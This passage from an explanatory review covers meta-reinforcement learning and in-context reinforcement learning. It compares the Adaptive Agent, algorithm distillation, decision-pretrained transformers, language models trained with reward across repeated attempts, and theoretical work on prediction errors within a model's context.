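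The frozen-weight test works as before, except that the experimenter clears the context instead of resetting the hidden state. Unlike in a recurrent network, the computation grows with the square of the history's length, because standard attention compares every step with all the earlier ones.

The outer loop also often learns from something other than reward. Suppose a bandit player has pulled left and got 0, then pulled right twice and got 1 and 0. Three well-known designs would train a network on this history in different ways:

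| Design | Training signal after this history |
|---|---|
| Adaptive Agent | The rewards that the network's own next choices earn |
| Algorithm distillation | The arm that a recorded learner pulled next |
| Decision-pretrained transformer | The arm that really is better |

Only the Adaptive Agent is meta-RL in the sense used so far, with both loops learning from reward.

### Reward training on billions of tasks

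In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) applied the training loop of RL² on a far larger scale. The agent moves through a simulated 3D world called XLand, which it sees in the first person. Each task combines a landscape, a goal and rules about objects. One rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when they come close together. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment, and a wrong combination can destroy an object it needs. After 10 to 40 seconds the world resets, but the agent keeps its memory and tries again, up to six times per task in training.

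The training pool contained 25 billion tasks, built from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. Most tasks drawn at random would have been too easy or too hard to teach the agent much, so the training program gave priority to tasks from which the agent still seemed to have the most to learn. The agent was trained mainly to maximise reward, but it also learned to predict upcoming rewards and values. For the first four billion steps, it partly imitated a smaller agent that had learned the same way.

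The team then froze the weights and tested the agent on 1,000 new tasks. On more than 80% of them, its score rose with further attempts. On another 30 tasks, which the researchers designed by hand, the agent and trained human players improved over a similar number of attempts. The human players reported lag that may have lowered their scores, so the comparison is better evidence about the speed of improvement than about skill. People could also solve a few tasks that the agent couldn't. One required using an object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand.

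A plain recurrent network of the same total size failed to adapt in this world. It reached most of the transformer's performance when the team let it attend to 64 of its past activations, a memory much like the one Ritter and colleagues added to their bandit network. So the plain network had mainly lacked access to its stored history.

### Imitating a learner's progress

Algorithm distillation produces a fast learner from the records of slow ones. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on each of many tasks. They saved every observation, action and reward, from the first clumsy attempts to skilled play. They then trained a transformer to predict the recorded actions by minimising

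L(θ) = −Σₜ log P_θ(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ),

summed over all the records. Here aₜ is the action the learner took, oₜ is what it observed, and hₜ₋₁ is its history up to that point.

The recorded learner keeps improving, so the best prediction of its next action is usually slightly better than the actions already in the context. When the transformer acts on its own predictions, those actions enter the context, and the next predictions improve on them. The context must be long enough to show improvement, and near-optimal learning required two to four episodes of history. A transformer trained only on expert play, which shows no improvement, failed to explore in most of the tasks.

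In one test, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door on a 9 × 9 grid. Fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of positions appeared in training. With its weights frozen and its context initially empty, the transformer became nearly optimal on combinations that were mostly new to it. In a 3D maze with a hidden platform, it came within 13% of an RL² agent that had trained for a billion steps.

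The transformer also learned from less experience than the algorithm it imitated, largely because of how the researchers prepared the records it trained on. The original algorithm ran up to 100 copies at once and pooled their experience, so each copy's record shows the full improvement but only a small part of the experience behind it. When the researchers used an algorithm with a single copy, they trained the transformer on every tenth episode, which made the recorded learner seem to improve ten times as fast.

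### Predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, dispensed with the recorded learner. (This is a different Lee from the author of the amygdala experiments.) Each training example for their decision-pretrained transformer consists of a log of interactions with some task, a current state s and the best action a* in that state. The log can come from random behaviour. Training minimises

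−Σⱼ log M_θ(a* | s, Dⱼ),

where Dⱼ is the first j interactions in the log and M_θ is the probability that the network gives to the best action. For the test, the weights are frozen and the log starts empty. The network draws an action from its predicted probabilities, adds the result to the log and repeats.

This training doesn't reward exploration, but Ortega and colleagues had shown that a network trained to predict an expert's choices learns Thompson sampling, so it tries different actions while it is unclear from the log which is best. Lee, Xie and colleagues proved a version of this result for tasks with many states, using a slightly modified procedure and assuming that the model fits its training distribution perfectly. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) adds proofs that transformers can implement both Thompson sampling and UCB-type methods, and that they can learn these methods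 through supervised training with enough suitable data.

On five-armed bandits, the trained network matched UCB and Thompson sampling, even when rewards were noisier than in training. A second bandit experiment is more informative about meta-learning. The arms' rewards depended on a few shared features, so pulling one arm gave information about the others. The training logs came from a Thompson sampler that did not use this structure, but the network did, and it performed nearly as well as a method that was given the features in advance. It must have learned the structure from the tasks rather than from the behaviour in the logs.

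The researchers also tested the network in a dark room of 100 squares, on 20 goal positions left out of training. Given a log of random wandering with an average return of 1.1, it earned 61.5 per episode. Without a log, it solved the tasks faster than algorithm distillation and ended with a higher return than RL². However, RL² ran for only four episodes, the number it was trained for, while the other methods ran for 40.

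The drawback is that someone has to know the best action during training, although the researchers found that the actions of agents trained separately on each task worked about as well. But an animal usually has neither a teacher to name the best action nor a complete record of another learner's progress. Both prediction-based designs are therefore good evidence that activations can carry out reinforcement learning, but they provide little evidence about whether reward could train a brain to do it.

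### The state of these designs in 2026

In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a decision-pretrained transformer with 928 million weights on 209 tasks from ten domains, including robot hands, driving and heating control. They held back 46 tasks for testing. With 2,500 steps of expert demonstration in its context, the model reached between 78% and 102% of the expert's score on the new tasks in four domains. In eight of the ten domains, it did about as well with an empty context as with demonstrations. On new robot-arm tasks, it scored 63 points higher than an earlier model trained by algorithm distillation, on a scale where the expert scores 100. The new model also trained on about three times as much data, so the change of method may explain only part of the gain.

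In four domains, the model performed almost as well as the expert on its training tasks from the very first episode. Training had already supplied most of the solution, so there was little left to learn from reward. Polubarov and colleagues acknowledge that the model still explores poorly. It also has separate input and output layers for each group of tasks, so it can't transfer to a domain with different sensors and controls.

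Other researchers are trying to reduce the computation that long histories require. In *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026) use one transformer to compress older history into a fixed-size summary and a second to process that summary along with recent steps. This method matched the final performance of ordinary algorithm distillation with a much shorter context. The summary is similar to the recurrent state that standard transformers lack.

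### Language models as reward learners

A language model first learns to predict text, so it isn't obvious that it should learn well from rewards in its context. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites bandit studies from 2024 and 2025, which often found that the leading models of the time explored unreliably unless they were trained to explore. Newer models are much better in unfamiliar environments, as GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games show, although those games aren't bandit problems.

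Lin and colleagues tested whether training on reward across repeated attempts would help. They used Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, and five games: rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, hangman, Wordle and blackjack. The model played each instance of a game three times, with all earlier attempts in its context, and its reward was the number of successes. A failed early attempt could therefore still increase the reward if it revealed something that helped a later attempt succeed. They trained a comparison model on the same games but rewarded it for a single attempt.

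The researchers then froze the weights and tested the 8-billion-weight models on two new games: finding a route through an unseen maze and guessing a hidden sequence in Mastermind. The table shows how often each model succeeded on its third attempt.

| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None on the games | 22% | 27% |
| Reward for a single attempt | 45% | 21% |
| Reward across three attempts | 55% | 59% |

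Both trained models practised the same games, so the difference between them is good evidence that the outer loop has to reward improvement across attempts. It is less clear why this helps. After a failed first attempt in the maze, the model trained across attempts visited 4.7 new positions on its second, compared with 4.1 for the single-attempt model and 1.6 for the untrained one. Most of the increase in exploration therefore appeared with single-attempt training alone. Training across attempts may have had more effect on how the model used what it found.

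A version with 14 billion weights matched OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2 on these games. The researchers chose the checkpoint that did best on the test games, which slightly inflates its result. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) reports a similar approach in which the model also uses written reflections on earlier episodes. Training again made the model's behaviour more varied and exploratory.

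Unlike the bandit networks, a language model has already been trained on text about games, mistakes and strategies, so reward training may teach it to use abilities it already has. Hoppmann and Scholz warn that without precise definitions it is hard to tell how far such abilities in large models count as meta-learning.

### Prediction errors inside the context

Success at a reward task doesn't show what the model computes. In 2024 Can Demircan, Marcel Binz and others looked for reward prediction errors inside Llama 3 70B, an open language model from Meta, while it did simple reward tasks, including a version of the two-step task. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that closely tracked prediction errors, and altering these features disrupted the model's later value estimates. Training on text alone was apparently enough to produce something like this calculation, at least in that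 model.

Theory suggests how written reasoning could extend it. A model that reasons in a chain of thought adds its own intermediate steps to its context before answering. Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, analysed a very simple case, a one-layer transformer with simplified attention that only has to estimate values from a record of n steps. They proved that, with suitable weights, each step of reasoning performs the update

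wₖ₊₁ = wₖ + (α/n) Σⱼ (Rⱼ₊₁ + γ xⱼ₊₁·wₖ − xⱼ·wₖ) xⱼ.

Here xⱼ is a list of numbers describing the state at step j, and xⱼ·wₖ is that state's estimated value after k steps of reasoning. The expression in brackets is the reward prediction error. The numbers in w are part of the context, so the estimates improve while the network's own weights stay fixed.

Suppose the record covers four visits to a single state, which gave a reward of 1 on three of them. With x = 1, γ = 0 and α = 0.5, the estimate starts at 0 and rises to 0.38, 0.56 and 0.66 over the first three steps of reasoning, approaching 0.75. If the true rate is 0.8, more reasoning can't close the remaining gap. In general, the bound on the error shrinks by a constant factor with each step of reasoning until it reaches a floor that depends on the length of the record, so reducing it further takes more experience.

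Xie and colleagues also proved that these weights minimise the training loss, and saw them emerge in small experiments. The proof covers estimating values but not choosing actions or exploring. It shows what one small network can do, and doesn't explain how a large language model reasons.

### Too few tasks, or unfamiliar ones

A network can do well on a small set of training tasks by memorising the solutions and identifying which one applies. Such a network may look like a fast learner until it is tested on a new task. The Adaptive Agents Team tested this by reducing the training pool from 25 billion tasks to 200 million. Scores on new tasks fell, especially for the larger of two transformers, which suggests that larger networks overfit a small pool more easily.

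The number of tasks matters less than how well they cover the family. In XLand, 200 million tasks were too few for the best results, whereas training on 80 goals was enough for the decision-pretrained transformer to find the other 20 in its dark room. The Bayesian account alone does not explain this success, because a learner whose prior contained exactly the 80 training goals would give the other 20 a probability of zero and never aim for them. The network probably treated neighbouring squares as similar, an inductive bias that let it generalise to the goals missing from its training.

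Networks trained on the same tasks by different methods can also learn different assumptions. Laskin and colleagues trained networks on ten-armed bandits in which the rewards favoured odd-numbered arms 95% of the time, then tested them on bandits that favoured even-numbered arms 95% of the time. RL² did well on the training bandits but did not adapt to the reversal. Algorithm distillation did almost as well as UCB, the algorithm it was trained to imitate. UCB has no built-in preference for odd arms, so the network learned from records of a search method that works for either kind. RL² was trained to earn reward, which favours using the bias towards odd arms. Even so, 5% of its training tasks favoured even arms, so an ideal learner would have tried the odd arms first and then the even ones.

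Methods can still differ widely in how well they handle unfamiliar tasks. In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) trained agents on ten or 45 kinds of simulated robot-arm task and tested them on kinds that had not appeared in training. Their system uses a small memory network for events within an episode and attention to combine summaries of earlier episodes. It succeeded more than half the time, well ahead of RL².

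This system complicates the frozen-weight test because its memory network changes its own weights by small gradient steps while the agent acts. Those changes last only until the end of the episode, and the rest of the network stays fixed. When the researchers switched off the gradient steps, agents trained on ten kinds of task succeeded about as often, so the steps can't explain most of the advantage over RL² there. The goal was visible in these tasks, so the agent mainly had to recognise which kind of task it was facing. Switching off the steps made performance considerably worse in a maze and a pushing task, where the agent had to discover hidden goals by acting. "Adaptation" can thus mean recognising a task or gathering missing information about it, and a system can be good at the first without being good at the second.

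A long history in the input doesn't guarantee that the network will use it, either. In the same maze, one transformer trained for comparison visited exactly the same squares in consecutive episodes, although it could have learned from its earlier failures. Najar and colleagues used the default settings for that transformer, so better tuning might have helped.

### Learning a rule for changing weights

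Meta-learning can also produce an explicit rule for updating weights. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Junhyuk Oh and other DeepMind researchers trained one network to set the targets towards which other networks, the agents, adjust their predictions and choices. They improved this rule according to how well a population of agents learned with it across many environments. The resulting rule outperformed hand-designed ones on Atari games and also did well on benchmarks that were not used to discover it. But agents that use it still learn by changing their weights, so they would stop learning if their weights were frozen, whereas an in-context learner would continue. In the terms of the 2019 review, Oh and colleagues used meta-learning to improve the slow process, and a rule like theirs could in principle serve as the outer loop for training an in-context learner.
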